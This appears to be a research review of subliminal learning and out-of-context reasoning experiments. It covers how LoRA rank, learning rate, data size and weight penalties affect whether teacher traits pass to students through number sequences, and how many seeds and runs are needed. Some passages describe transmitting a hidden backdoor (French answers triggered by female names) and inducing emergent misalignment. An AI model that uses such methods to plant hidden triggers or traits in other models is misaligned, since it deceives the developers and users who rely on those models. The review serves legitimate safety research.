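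The same study tested the inverted U using cat students trained on 10,000 sequences with three seeds. At the shared learning rate of 0.0002, the inverted U appeared again. The researchers then swept the learning rate separately for every rank and for full fine-tuning, leaving out students that no longer wrote sensible text. With tuned rates, the trait score fell steadily as the rank rose.

The learning rate therefore accounts for the weak results at low ranks, but not at high ranks. With 10,000 sequences, the cat preference barely appeared with rank-256 LoRA or full fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported a negative result for full fine-tuning based on a proper learning-rate sweep.

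### How more data changed the result

Feng and colleagues then increased the number of distinct sequences, again tuning the learning rate for each LoRA rank. The step counts below follow from their batch size of 66.

| Distinct sequences | Epochs | Steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | about 450 | strong at the lowest ranks, weak from rank 32 up | no clear effect |
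| 25,800 | 2 | about 780 | falls steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 | little or no effect |
| 500,000 | 1 | about 7,600 | strong at every rank tested | strong |

When trained on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 LoRA student named the cat in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the scores were nearly the same across LoRA ranks, and full fine-tuning also transferred the preference. The larger datasets also required more training steps, but the 40-epoch repetition test suggests that the extra steps alone would not have been enough.

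The amount of data that full fine-tuning needs also depends on the trait. One fully fine-tuned owl student reached 86% after a million sequences. For dogs, full fine-tuning produced the preference only at a million sequences, so an experiment that stopped at half a million would have missed it.

The claim that full fine-tuning does not transmit the trait was therefore correct for 10,000 sequences from a teacher given an instruction, but wrong in general. The claim that low ranks work best is similarly limited, since their advantage had almost disappeared at 500,000 sequences.

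How the teacher gets its preference also matters. Morgulis and Hewitt used a trained steering vector instead of an instruction, and found that full fine-tuning passed the preference to the student with only 10,000 sequences. When Feng and colleagues repeated this with one seed, fully fine-tuned students again acquired the preference, though less strongly than LoRA students for owls and cats and about as strongly for dogs. LoRA scores were about the same from rank 1 to rank 256. There is thus no fixed number of examples below which full fine-tuning fails, perhaps because a steered teacher leaves a clearer signal in its numbers.

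### A high rank that worked after all

Even the failure of high ranks on 10,000 sequences turned out to depend on a training choice. Feng and colleagues added penalties that keep the adapter's weights small. One of them, the L2 penalty, shrinks every adapter weight θ after each training step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ,

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried λ from 10 to 1,000. At the highest learning rate and penalty in their grid, each step removes 20% of every weight, which is much harsher than the weight decay people normally use in fine-tuning.

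A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences without a penalty named the cat in 0% of its answers. With a tuned L2 penalty, it named the cat in 78%, and a rank-256 student did so in 79%. An ordinary rank-8 student named it in 62%. The penalty also concentrated the rank-128 student's change mostly in one of 128 possible directions, with an effective rank of about 1.4.

Feng and colleagues describe a low rank, a weight penalty and more distinct data as forms of regularisation, meaning anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions. On this account, the preference is the simple solution, so anything that discourages memorising makes the model more likely to learn it. Their large adapter memorised 10,000 sequences within a few epochs, but half a million are harder to memorise, so learning the preference becomes the easier way to predict the numbers.

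This is close to the two solutions proposed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The studies disagree mainly about what determines which solution the student finds, and the penalty results suggest that it is not LoRA itself. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and penalties may not make subliminal learning work with every method. In a related setting, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions and its students come to favour Catholicism, the best penalty raised a fully fine-tuned student's score only from 14% to 21%.

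### Tuning for the trait or for the loss

Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate to maximize the trait score, which measures how strongly the student shows the preference. This makes sense for testing whether a method can transmit a trait at all. But someone who fine-tunes a model on such data for another purpose would probably choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

How the learning rate is chosen makes a large difference. When Feng and colleagues selected rates by held-out loss on the number sequences, preferences for cats and dolphins still declined as rank increased. Preferences for owls and dogs barely appeared at any rank, because the rates that gave the lowest loss were too low to transmit them. These runs used one seed per setting, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the pattern held across all ranks.

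An experimenter could therefore tune every rank carefully by its training-task score and still conclude that owl preferences do not transfer. The gap between the two scores in Mixture of Functions suggests that the same could happen on a latent-variable task. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, too, a low training loss did not guarantee subliminal learning, since students trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam reached a similar loss without acquiring the trait.

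### Evidence from a second model and another measure

The data-size results above come mostly from one group working with Qwen2.5-7B. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) partly check them with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. They trained students on 100,000 number sequences at ranks 8, 64 and 256, covering three animals and three colours with two seeds each.

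In answers to a question about favourites, the log-probability of the trait rose by an average of 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. These gains correspond to multiplying the trait's probability by about 48 and 31. The log-probability rose for all 12 students at every rank.

This result may not contradict the inverted U. Amjith and colleagues note that the two studies differ in model and measure. They also used ten times as much data, and a larger dataset flattened the rank trend in Qwen2.5-7B too. The difference in measure matters because a thirtyfold rise in probability, from 0.01% to 0.3%, would seldom show in sampled answers.

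More data also strengthened the effect in this model. Training on numbers moved the student's internal representations of unrelated pictures towards those of pictures of the trait. The shift was 0.81% of the full distance after 10,000 sequences and 5.44% after 100,000.

The study also includes a test of full fine-tuning, in which the researchers used cat students as the text encoder of an image generator, the part that converts a written prompt into a form the generator can use. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 12.5 to 30.2) and LoRA students raised it by 9.9 (3.7 to 16.7). This shows the trait appearing without LoRA, in a second model and in work by another research group. Because the intervals overlap, it does not show that full fine-tuning works better.

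### What the LoRA Artifact study still gets right

The inverted U is a real result at the settings the researchers used, and Feng and colleagues reproduced it for cats. Those settings were reasonable, since Cloud and colleagues had also trained their open models with LoRA at rank 8. There is also wide agreement that full fine-tuning does little with 10,000 sequences from a teacher that has only an instruction. The researchers acknowledged that they had tried only some of the possible training settings, and they expected other combinations to produce further results.

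*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also reports that a preference often disappears if the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) changes between training and testing. One set of wolf students, trained at rank 8 with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results neither support nor weaken this finding.

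The best rank changed with the prompt too. For wolves, it was 32 with Qwen's default prompt and 8 with the ChatGPT prompt, at the same learning rate. The name in the prompt appears to trigger the preferences. When the researchers turned the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the cat and eagle preferences. When they turned it on everywhere else, the preferences mostly vanished.

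A latent-variable experiment could fail for the same reason if its training documents and test questions use different system prompts. Testing with the training prompt is worthwhile before a large sweep, because a mismatch may cause failure at any rank or learning rate.

### Results that still conflict

The data-size explanation does not fit the eagle results well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences named the eagle in 71.9% of its answers, which should not happen if high ranks need far more data than that. Feng and colleagues tested cats, owls, dogs and dolphins in their main comparison of ranks, but not eagles or wolves. The amount of data a high rank needs may vary greatly between traits, as it does for full fine-tuning.

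Studies also conflict on which animal preferences can transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference transferred only if its steering vector could make the original model name the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for frogs, rabbits, giraffes and raccoons could not do this, and students did not acquire those preferences. But Feng and colleagues found strong transfer for frogs and rabbits in the same model, using rank 1 and a higher learning rate, with one run for each animal. The vectors may therefore predict which traits transfer easily at common settings. Training length can also matter. Blank and colleagues' students learned a preference for peacocks in ten epochs but not in two.

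The two studies also differ on Llama-3.1-8B. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning under LoRA, while the other study found almost none for cats, eagles and wolves. Blank and colleagues' main LoRA setting has an α/r of 4, compared with 1 in the other study, which may have trained their students more strongly. A learning-rate sweep on Llama would test this.

The studies also disagree about whether subliminal learning needs an optimiser like Adam. Blank and colleagues found that it does, and that plain stochastic gradient descent fails. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates and mask the weaker signal from the trait. The LoRA Artifact study, however, found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam.

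Feng and colleagues obtained the effect with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the rate they used with Adam. It worked with 100,000 distinct sequences but not with 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times, although both runs took about 4,500 steps. This shows that Adam is not necessary, but it doesn't explain why one group succeeded with plain gradient descent on what seems to have been its usual 10,000 sequences when two other groups did not.

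The least settled conflict is about preference pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour one over the other. Researchers can pass on a trait by selecting, from an existing dataset, pairs for which an instruction such as "You really love owls" makes the teacher lean more towards the preferred answer.

Feng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B on such pairs and counted stories with owls. Wherever the preference transferred, LoRA transmitted it more strongly than full fine-tuning. As the LoRA rank increased, the effect weakened on some datasets and stayed flat on others. The group's preliminary experiments, which used the same model and trait and also tuned the learning rate at each rank, had instead found that owls appeared more often as the rank increased.

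The later study does not discuss this reversal. One possible cause is a change in the coherence rule. The preliminary experiments kept only settings at which every story was coherent, while the later study required 90% of stories to be coherent. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and the stricter rule could exclude the rates at which they transmit the trait best. The researchers also changed the measure, from a word count on one story prompt to a language model's judgement on ten. Rescoring the students from the preliminary experiments with the new rule and measure would show whether the trend depends on these changes.

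### Traits that need more than one direction

A low rank should stop helping when the student has to learn something that a single direction can't represent. Feng and colleagues tested this with a backdoor. The teacher answered in French if a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students were trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token in number sequences.

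The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and even less well at rank 32 and above. This inverted U remained after tuning the learning rate at each rank. Full fine-tuning did not transmit the backdoor at any learning rate, even though the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities on the numbers as well as the LoRA students did. The experiment used only one teacher, which had learned the backdoor through a rank-8 adapter, so the best student rank may partly reflect the rank of the teacher's adapter.

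In another test, the student learned to count letters from the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. LoRA improved the student's counting by about the same amount at ranks from 1 to 128, and full fine-tuning improved it about half as much. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the students' accuracy levelled off at a rank of about 16.

This may matter for latent-variable tasks, since one added direction was enough for a single hidden city in the Gemma experiments but may not be enough for five. If the pattern from subliminal learning carries over, the five-city run would do best at a somewhat higher rank. An experimenter could test this with separate one-city and five-city runs at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64, sweeping the learning rate at each rank.

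## Running several seeds and reading the spread

Many of the comparisons so far use only one to three runs per setting. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Having few seeds is a particular problem for out-of-context reasoning, because runs that learn the training data equally well can still score differently on the OOCR questions.

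### How runs with the same training loss come apart

Training data often fit more than one rule, and a low training loss doesn't show which one the model has learned. For example, a model trained to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is the correct English rule, or to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results only on sentences such as "My unicorn that can sing does move", where the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the other gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

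In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on this task, with 80 seeds per setting. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences contained hints pointing to one or the other. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all the hints pointed to the correct one.

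The same study found a similar split in a pretrained model. The researchers randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because they did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The training losses across 80 seeds formed a single smooth group rather than two.

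A model trained on the distances for City 50337 could similarly either treat the code name as Paris or learn a separate numerical pattern for it. If the seed affects which of these a run learns, two runs with the same training-task score could have very different OOCR scores. No published study seems to have tested this on a latent-variable task with many runs that differ only in seed.

The order of the training examples can be enough to make some runs generalise much worse than others. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision models to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. They used five seeds per setting and report that the seeds changed only the order of the examples. The model that generalised best was nearly perfect on unfamiliar kinds of objects with four seeds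 and much worse with the fifth. The second-best model did much worse with two of its five seeds than with the rest. The main results give medians, which for the best model were at least 96.7% on all three unfamiliar datasets, so its poor run appears only in a footnote and an appendix.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the starting weights and the data order each contribute to the spread in loss. The researchers trained five language models from scratch for each condition:

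| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone therefore produces most of the spread, and fixing the data order would do little to reduce it. Standard deviations from five models are rough estimates, but the researchers say the result fits earlier work in which a small disturbance was enough to cause most of the variation.

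Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules and found that emergent misalignment mostly followed training loss, so it may depend less on which solution a run finds. They acknowledge that their runs may have reached different solutions that all cause misalignment. Repeating one schedule with many seeds would be a more direct test.

### A spread around one score, or two groups

The table below shows ten runs at each of two settings. **All of its scores are invented.**

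| Setting | OOCR scores of the ten runs (%) | Mean | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48, 51, 52, 53, 54, 56, 57, 58, 60, 61 | 55 | 1.3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91, 92 | 55 | 14.3 |

The mean of 55% is a good guess for the next run at setting A but not at setting B, where no run scored between 4% and 88%. Setting B's larger error bar shows that the results vary, but readers could still think a typical run scores about 55%. It would be more useful to report that six of the ten runs succeeded, with scores around 90%.

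When runs fall into two groups, the mean is

pS + (1 − p)F,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, S is their average score and F is the average score of the runs that fail. A new learning rate could raise the mean by making success more common or by making the successful runs better, and the mean alone doesn't show which happened.

In the grammar experiment, three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. If seven in ten six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, even though each had learned a definite rule.

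The published averages for latent-variable tasks also don't show how much the runs differed. Over ten runs, GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time. That average could come from ten runs that were each right about two-thirds of the time, or from six or seven that were nearly always right and others that almost never were.

Some results do look like an ordinary spread. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the original in every case, so the seed affected the size of the effect but not its direction. Randomness in sampling the answers can account for part of a spread like this.

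*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) avoided sampling noise by always taking the model's most likely next token. Only the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the data changed between runs. The variation between runs was still roughly twice as large as the error bar that studies usually report, which does not account for this variation.

A single seed can also create a false trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), one seed's error rate fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, which looked like a benefit of more data. The researchers then trained with three new seeds at each size, and the average error rate stayed at about 0.040 at every size.

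Runs with equal scores can still differ on individual items. Two of the seeds in that study had the same error rate of 0.039 but disagreed on 17 test items. In a five-city OOCR experiment, one run might identify Paris and Tokyo while another identifies Lagos and New York, and both would score 40%. The result for each city is therefore worth recording along with the average.

### Checking whether a split is real

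The scoring method can split runs into two groups even when the model's knowledge varies smoothly across them. A top-p cutoff, for instance, can turn a small difference in probability between runs into a large difference in score. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with measures based on loss, and the two groups remained. With an open-weight model, an OOCR experimenter can do the same check by plotting the probability of the correct answer for every run.

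Some runs in the lower group may just need more training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied saved checkpoints of Pythia models at five sizes, with ten seeds for each. In the smaller models, some seeds never learned a simple repetition task. At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training, and the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly each time.

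The researchers traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model uses at each position. When they copied the patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. The rest of the model had therefore learned most of what it needed before the score jumped.

These models were being pretrained, but timing can also vary between seeds in fine-tuning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained Qwen3-235B on insecure code, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Someone who stopped both runs at step 20 could have reported that only one seed produced misalignment.

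More data can also stop runs from splitting into two groups. In the multiple-choice experiment, most models failed when questions made up 5% of the data, and the runs split at 10%. Above 20%, all 80 models reached about the guessing rate or better. If only some seeds succeed on a latent-variable task, the setting may be close to where success becomes reliable, so more distinct examples are worth trying.

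### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein found significant emergent misalignment with both of their seeds in two of 12 open models, and with only one seed in another three. (Their text says six models never showed it, but their table lists seven, which brings the total to 12.) The scores below are the number of points, out of ten, by which a model trained on insecure code was less aligned than one trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

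| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

In each of the last three rows, the models moved in the same direction with both seeds, but the smaller change was not significant. This looks more like variation in the size of the change than a success with one seed and a failure with the other, though two seeds are too few to be sure.

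The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. This may be chance: if each seed were equally likely to give the larger effect in each model, the same seed would do so in all five about 6% of the time. Alternatively, each seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, and the second order may have encouraged misalignment more. Training with several more orders would show whether order matters.

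*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao and colleagues) tests whether emergent misalignment and its reversal are robust by varying the order of training on good and bad financial advice, the LoRA setup, and the length of the good answers. Emergent misalignment occurred in both LoRA setups, but it was no longer easy to reverse when answer lengths were matched.

They also checked a reported internal sign of misalignment, a sudden change in the direction the LoRA weights move. They saw one at about step 200 with a single adapter, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases.

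Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their results support this conclusion best for claims about reversal and internal signs. They report no repeat runs with other seeds, so some of their smaller findings are hard to interpret. For example, misalignment fluctuated more in models trained on good advice first, but a run with another seed might have given a different result with the same training order.

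### Different weights with the same behaviour

Two runs can end with very different weights and still behave alike. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rank-32 LoRA, using two seeds at each of three learning rates. The cosine similarity between the two seeds' weight updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

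The researchers attribute the low similarity to the random starting values of LoRA's A matrix. A simplified calculation shows why these matter so much. B starts at zero, so after one step of plain gradient descent the update BA is proportional to

−GAᵀA,

where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Suppose G mostly connects one input direction v to one output direction u, so that G ≈ uvᵀ. The update then writes to the same output direction u whatever A is, but it reads from the input direction AᵀAv, which changes with every seed.

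For two independent random A matrices with r rows and k columns, the similarity between their input directions is about r/(r + k), or about 0.01 when r = 32 and k = 2,560. In the trained models, the similarity between seeds was 0.99 for the main output directions and 0.07 for the main input directions. The input similarity probably exceeds 0.01 because training also changes A. This could also explain why the two seeds' updates were more alike at higher learning rates, where A changes more.

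Nikolich and colleagues consider the two seeds to have reached the same solution. They averaged the two updates and found that the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher, whereas separate solutions often have a region of high loss between them. But they measured this loss on answers to mathematics problems, which resemble the training data, so two models could pass this test and still differ on other kinds of questions.

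*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* provides more direct evidence. Its steering vectors generally produced OOCR, even though five runs on the same function gave dissimilar vectors. Low similarity between weights or vectors therefore doesn't show that a result failed to replicate, so the experimenter should compare the runs' scores instead.

### Seeds used before training begins

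Many experiments involve randomness before the final training run, such as when training a teacher model or sampling its answers. Repeating only the final run can make a result look more reliable than it is.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) shows how much running several seeds can matter. The researchers fine-tuned series of models, each starting with a model that had a trait such as hopelessness, and looked for series in which the trait grew stronger. They then repeated selected series, either keeping the original first model or retraining it with a new seed.

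| Series | Trait grew, same first model | Trait grew, retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, standard version | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness, each model continuing from the one before | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All repeated series | 25.3% | 0.6% |

The growth of hopelessness depended almost entirely on one particular first model, but it would have looked fairly reliable if the researchers had repeated only the later steps. Subliminal-learning experiments have a similar weakness when every student learns from the same teacher, as in the experiment with the French-language backdoor. Running several student seeds shows how reliably that teacher passes on its trait, but other teachers might give different results.

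The seed used to generate the training data can also cause problems. Blank and colleagues generated the number sequences they released with roughly 30,000 requests to a teacher model, all with the same sampling seed. A sampler lays the probabilities of the possible next tokens end to end and picks the token whose section contains a random number between 0 and 1. With a fixed seed, the first random number is the same for every request, so similar prompts often get the same first answer.

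This fault made the sequences less varied. The entropy of the first number was 6.7 bits, compared with 9.6 bits in newly generated data. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to 2ᴴ equally likely values, so these entropies correspond to about 100 and about 780 values.

The fault makes it harder to compare dataset sizes for subliminal learning. The sets of 10,000 and 25,800 sequences came from this release, while the set of 500,000 was newly generated. Some of the improvement at 500,000 may come from greater variety within each thousand sequences. The fault can't explain the improvement between the two smaller sets, because both have it.

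### A plan for repeated runs

An experimenter who can afford it should vary the training seed, the data sample and the code names separately. For the City 50337 task, that would mean four groups of runs at one setting:

| Group | Training seed | Distances in the training file | Code names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new each time | same | same |
| 2 | same | new each time | same |
| 3 | same | same | new each time |
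| 4 | new each time | new each time | new each time |

Group 1 measures between-run variance in the strict sense. Groups 2 and 3 will also include some of this variance, because any change to the data alters the course of training, even with the same seed, so their spread should be compared with group 1's. If new code names produce a much wider spread than new seeds do, some names are probably easier for the model to use than others. If the spreads are about equal, the names probably matter little.

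With a smaller budget, group 4 is the best choice for a claim that should hold for new names and data, and group 1 is better for comparing two training methods on the same file.

1. Before generating data, check that every request uses a different sampling seed. Afterwards, count how often each first answer occurs and look for duplicates.
2. Record the seed for each random choice separately, including the ones used to train a teacher model.
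3. Choose the cutoff for a successful run before looking at the results. In one experiment on addition, Zhao and colleagues counted runs with an accuracy above 20%.
4. Plot every run as its own point, with the training-task score on one axis and the OOCR score on the other. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, plots all three seeds of each fine-tuned model.
5. If the points form two groups, report the number of runs in each and their typical scores. Then train some of the failed runs for longer, and check whether the probability of the correct answer has started to rise.
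6. Keep the failed runs in the results. Exclude a run only if it fails a coherence check chosen in advance, and report how many runs this removed.

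## Working out how many settings and runs are needed

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on the claim it has to support. A few clear successes can show that a model is able to do OOCR. It takes far more runs to rule out an effect that only some seeds produce, or to show that one fine-tuning method beats another by a few points.

The examples below assume that OOCR scores from repeated runs at the same setting have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. **This figure is invented**, because nobody seems to have published a reliable one for a latent-variable task. It would be better to use the standard deviation from one's own runs.

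### How easily a few runs can miss an effect

Suppose a fraction p of all runs at a setting succeed. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To keep this at or below 5%, the experimenter needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

That means 5 runs if half of all runs succeed, 9 if 30% do, and 29 if 10% do. The rule is a special case of a formula in *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) for the best of n scores. The probability that the best score is at most v is the probability that a single score is at most v, raised to the power n, because the best score is at most v only if every score is.

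If all n runs fail, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound on p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | All fail if p = 50% | All fail if p = 30% | All fail if p = 10% | Upper bound on p after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

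An experimenter who sees no OOCR in three runs therefore can't rule out that most seeds would succeed.

The bound also applies only to runs like the ten in the sample. If all ten share a training file whose code names happen to be hard for the model to use, they may all fail for that reason, so the 26% bound applies only to that file. An experimenter also cannot calculate a single bound by combining all the runs in a sweep. No successes in 63 runs would give a bound of 5% if every run had the same setting, but most runs in a sweep may have used learning rates at which OOCR was impossible.

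### Why more questions can't replace more runs

Let R be the variance between runs and Q the variance of a single answer's score around its run's average. With n runs and m questions per run, the variance of the overall mean is

R/n + Q/(nm),

provided that the errors on different questions are independent. More questions shrink only the Q term. With a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, and answers that are right about half the time (a standard deviation of 50 points), the standard error comes out as follows:

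| Runs | Questions per run | Total answers | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 points |

Ten runs with 30 questions each give a more precise mean than three runs with 1,000 questions each, even though they use a tenth as many answers. With only three runs, the standard error would be 8.7 points even if the number of questions were unlimited.

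In practice, every run usually answers the same questions, so the errors are not independent. If the test happens to contain easy questions, it raises every run's score. To allow for this, split Q into D, the variance in difficulty between questions, and E, the remaining randomness in the answers. The variance of the mean is then

R/n + D/m + E/(nm),

and more runs do nothing to reduce D/m.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. This gives D = 1/12 and E = 1/6. D/m alone then adds an error of 5.9 points with 24 shared questions and 2.0 points with 200, however many runs there are.

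The spread between runs does not include this error, because all the runs are tested on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about experiments that vary only the training seed. An error bar calculated from such runs is therefore valid for those questions but too narrow for a claim about similar questions in general.

The same holds for anything else the runs have in common. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general formula. If each run's score has variance V and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

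V/n + ((n − 1)/n)ρV,

which approaches ρV as n grows. A replication of subliminal learning, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), is a case where this matters. It used five student seeds per condition, but all five trained on the same teacher-generated dataset. Its 95% intervals therefore don't cover differences between datasets.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much precision is lost when runs share choices, using five tasks with older, smaller models. Even on the most favourable task, a large number of runs that varied only the starting weights was no more precise than two runs in which everything varied, including the search for good settings. When they also varied the data and every other random choice except that search, the runs were as precise as 2 to 100 fully varied ones, depending on the task. Like varying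 those choices, drawing new distances and code names for each City 50337 run takes little extra compute, and it makes the average a more trustworthy estimate for new data.

### Counting questions and sampling answers

Many OOCR tests include several phrasings of the same question, which add less information than the same number of distinct questions would. Miller gives the example of 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, making 2,500 questions. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. In an experiment on five cities, a hundred phrasings cover only five cities, so the effective number of questions may be much closer to five than to a hundred. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates confidence intervals that account for such groups.

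Sampling several answers to each question reduces only E. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two samples per question cut the question-related variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. If the answer is a single token, reading the probability of the correct answer from the model gives the full two-thirds reduction without sampling.

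Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, also removes the randomness but can make the estimate worse. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model would get right 60% of the time always counts as right, and one it would get right 40% of the time always counts as wrong. In Miller's example, this triples D from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so it makes sense only if the experimenter wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature.

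### How wide is an interval from three runs?

The usual 95% interval for a mean is the average plus or minus ts/√n, where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a factor that is larger when there are fewer runs.

| Runs | t | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if s = 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 37 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 19 points |
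| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 11 points |

Going from three runs to ten makes the interval about 3.5 times narrower. A factor of about 1.8 comes from √n, and the rest comes from estimating the standard deviation more precisely. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 times the observed one, and with ten runs that range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

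Planning an experiment around the spread from a small pilot is risky. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, used six runs to estimate how many seeds were needed and warns that its estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. After six runs, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one, so the number of runs needed could vary about fifteenfold.

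The spread also has to be measured on the OOCR score itself, because another score from the same runs may barely vary. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in seed. The standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy, but 28.9 points for the share of images for which a program could prove that a small change to the image would not alter the model's answer. The accuracies were so close partly because Le and Cao stopped training once a model reached 99.4% accuracy, but OOCR experimenters often do something similar when they train until the model has learned the training task.

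In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three language models trained with the same settings but different seeds differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or training method produced. All three wrote their reasoning in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

The t-interval assumes that scores cluster around one average. When runs split into successes and failures, an interval for the share of successes is more useful. Six successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of 26% to 88%, so even after ten runs it is unclear whether runs usually succeed.

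### Runs needed to compare two settings

Suppose the true difference between two settings is Δ and the standard deviation between runs is σ. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level, each setting needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/Δ)² ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to a measured standard deviation of about 5 points. The last column uses the invented 15 points.

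| True difference | Runs per setting if σ = 5 | Runs per setting if σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1 | 4 |
| 10 points | 4 | 36 |
| 5 points | 16 | 142 |
| 3 points | 44 | 393 |
| 2 points | 99 | 884 |

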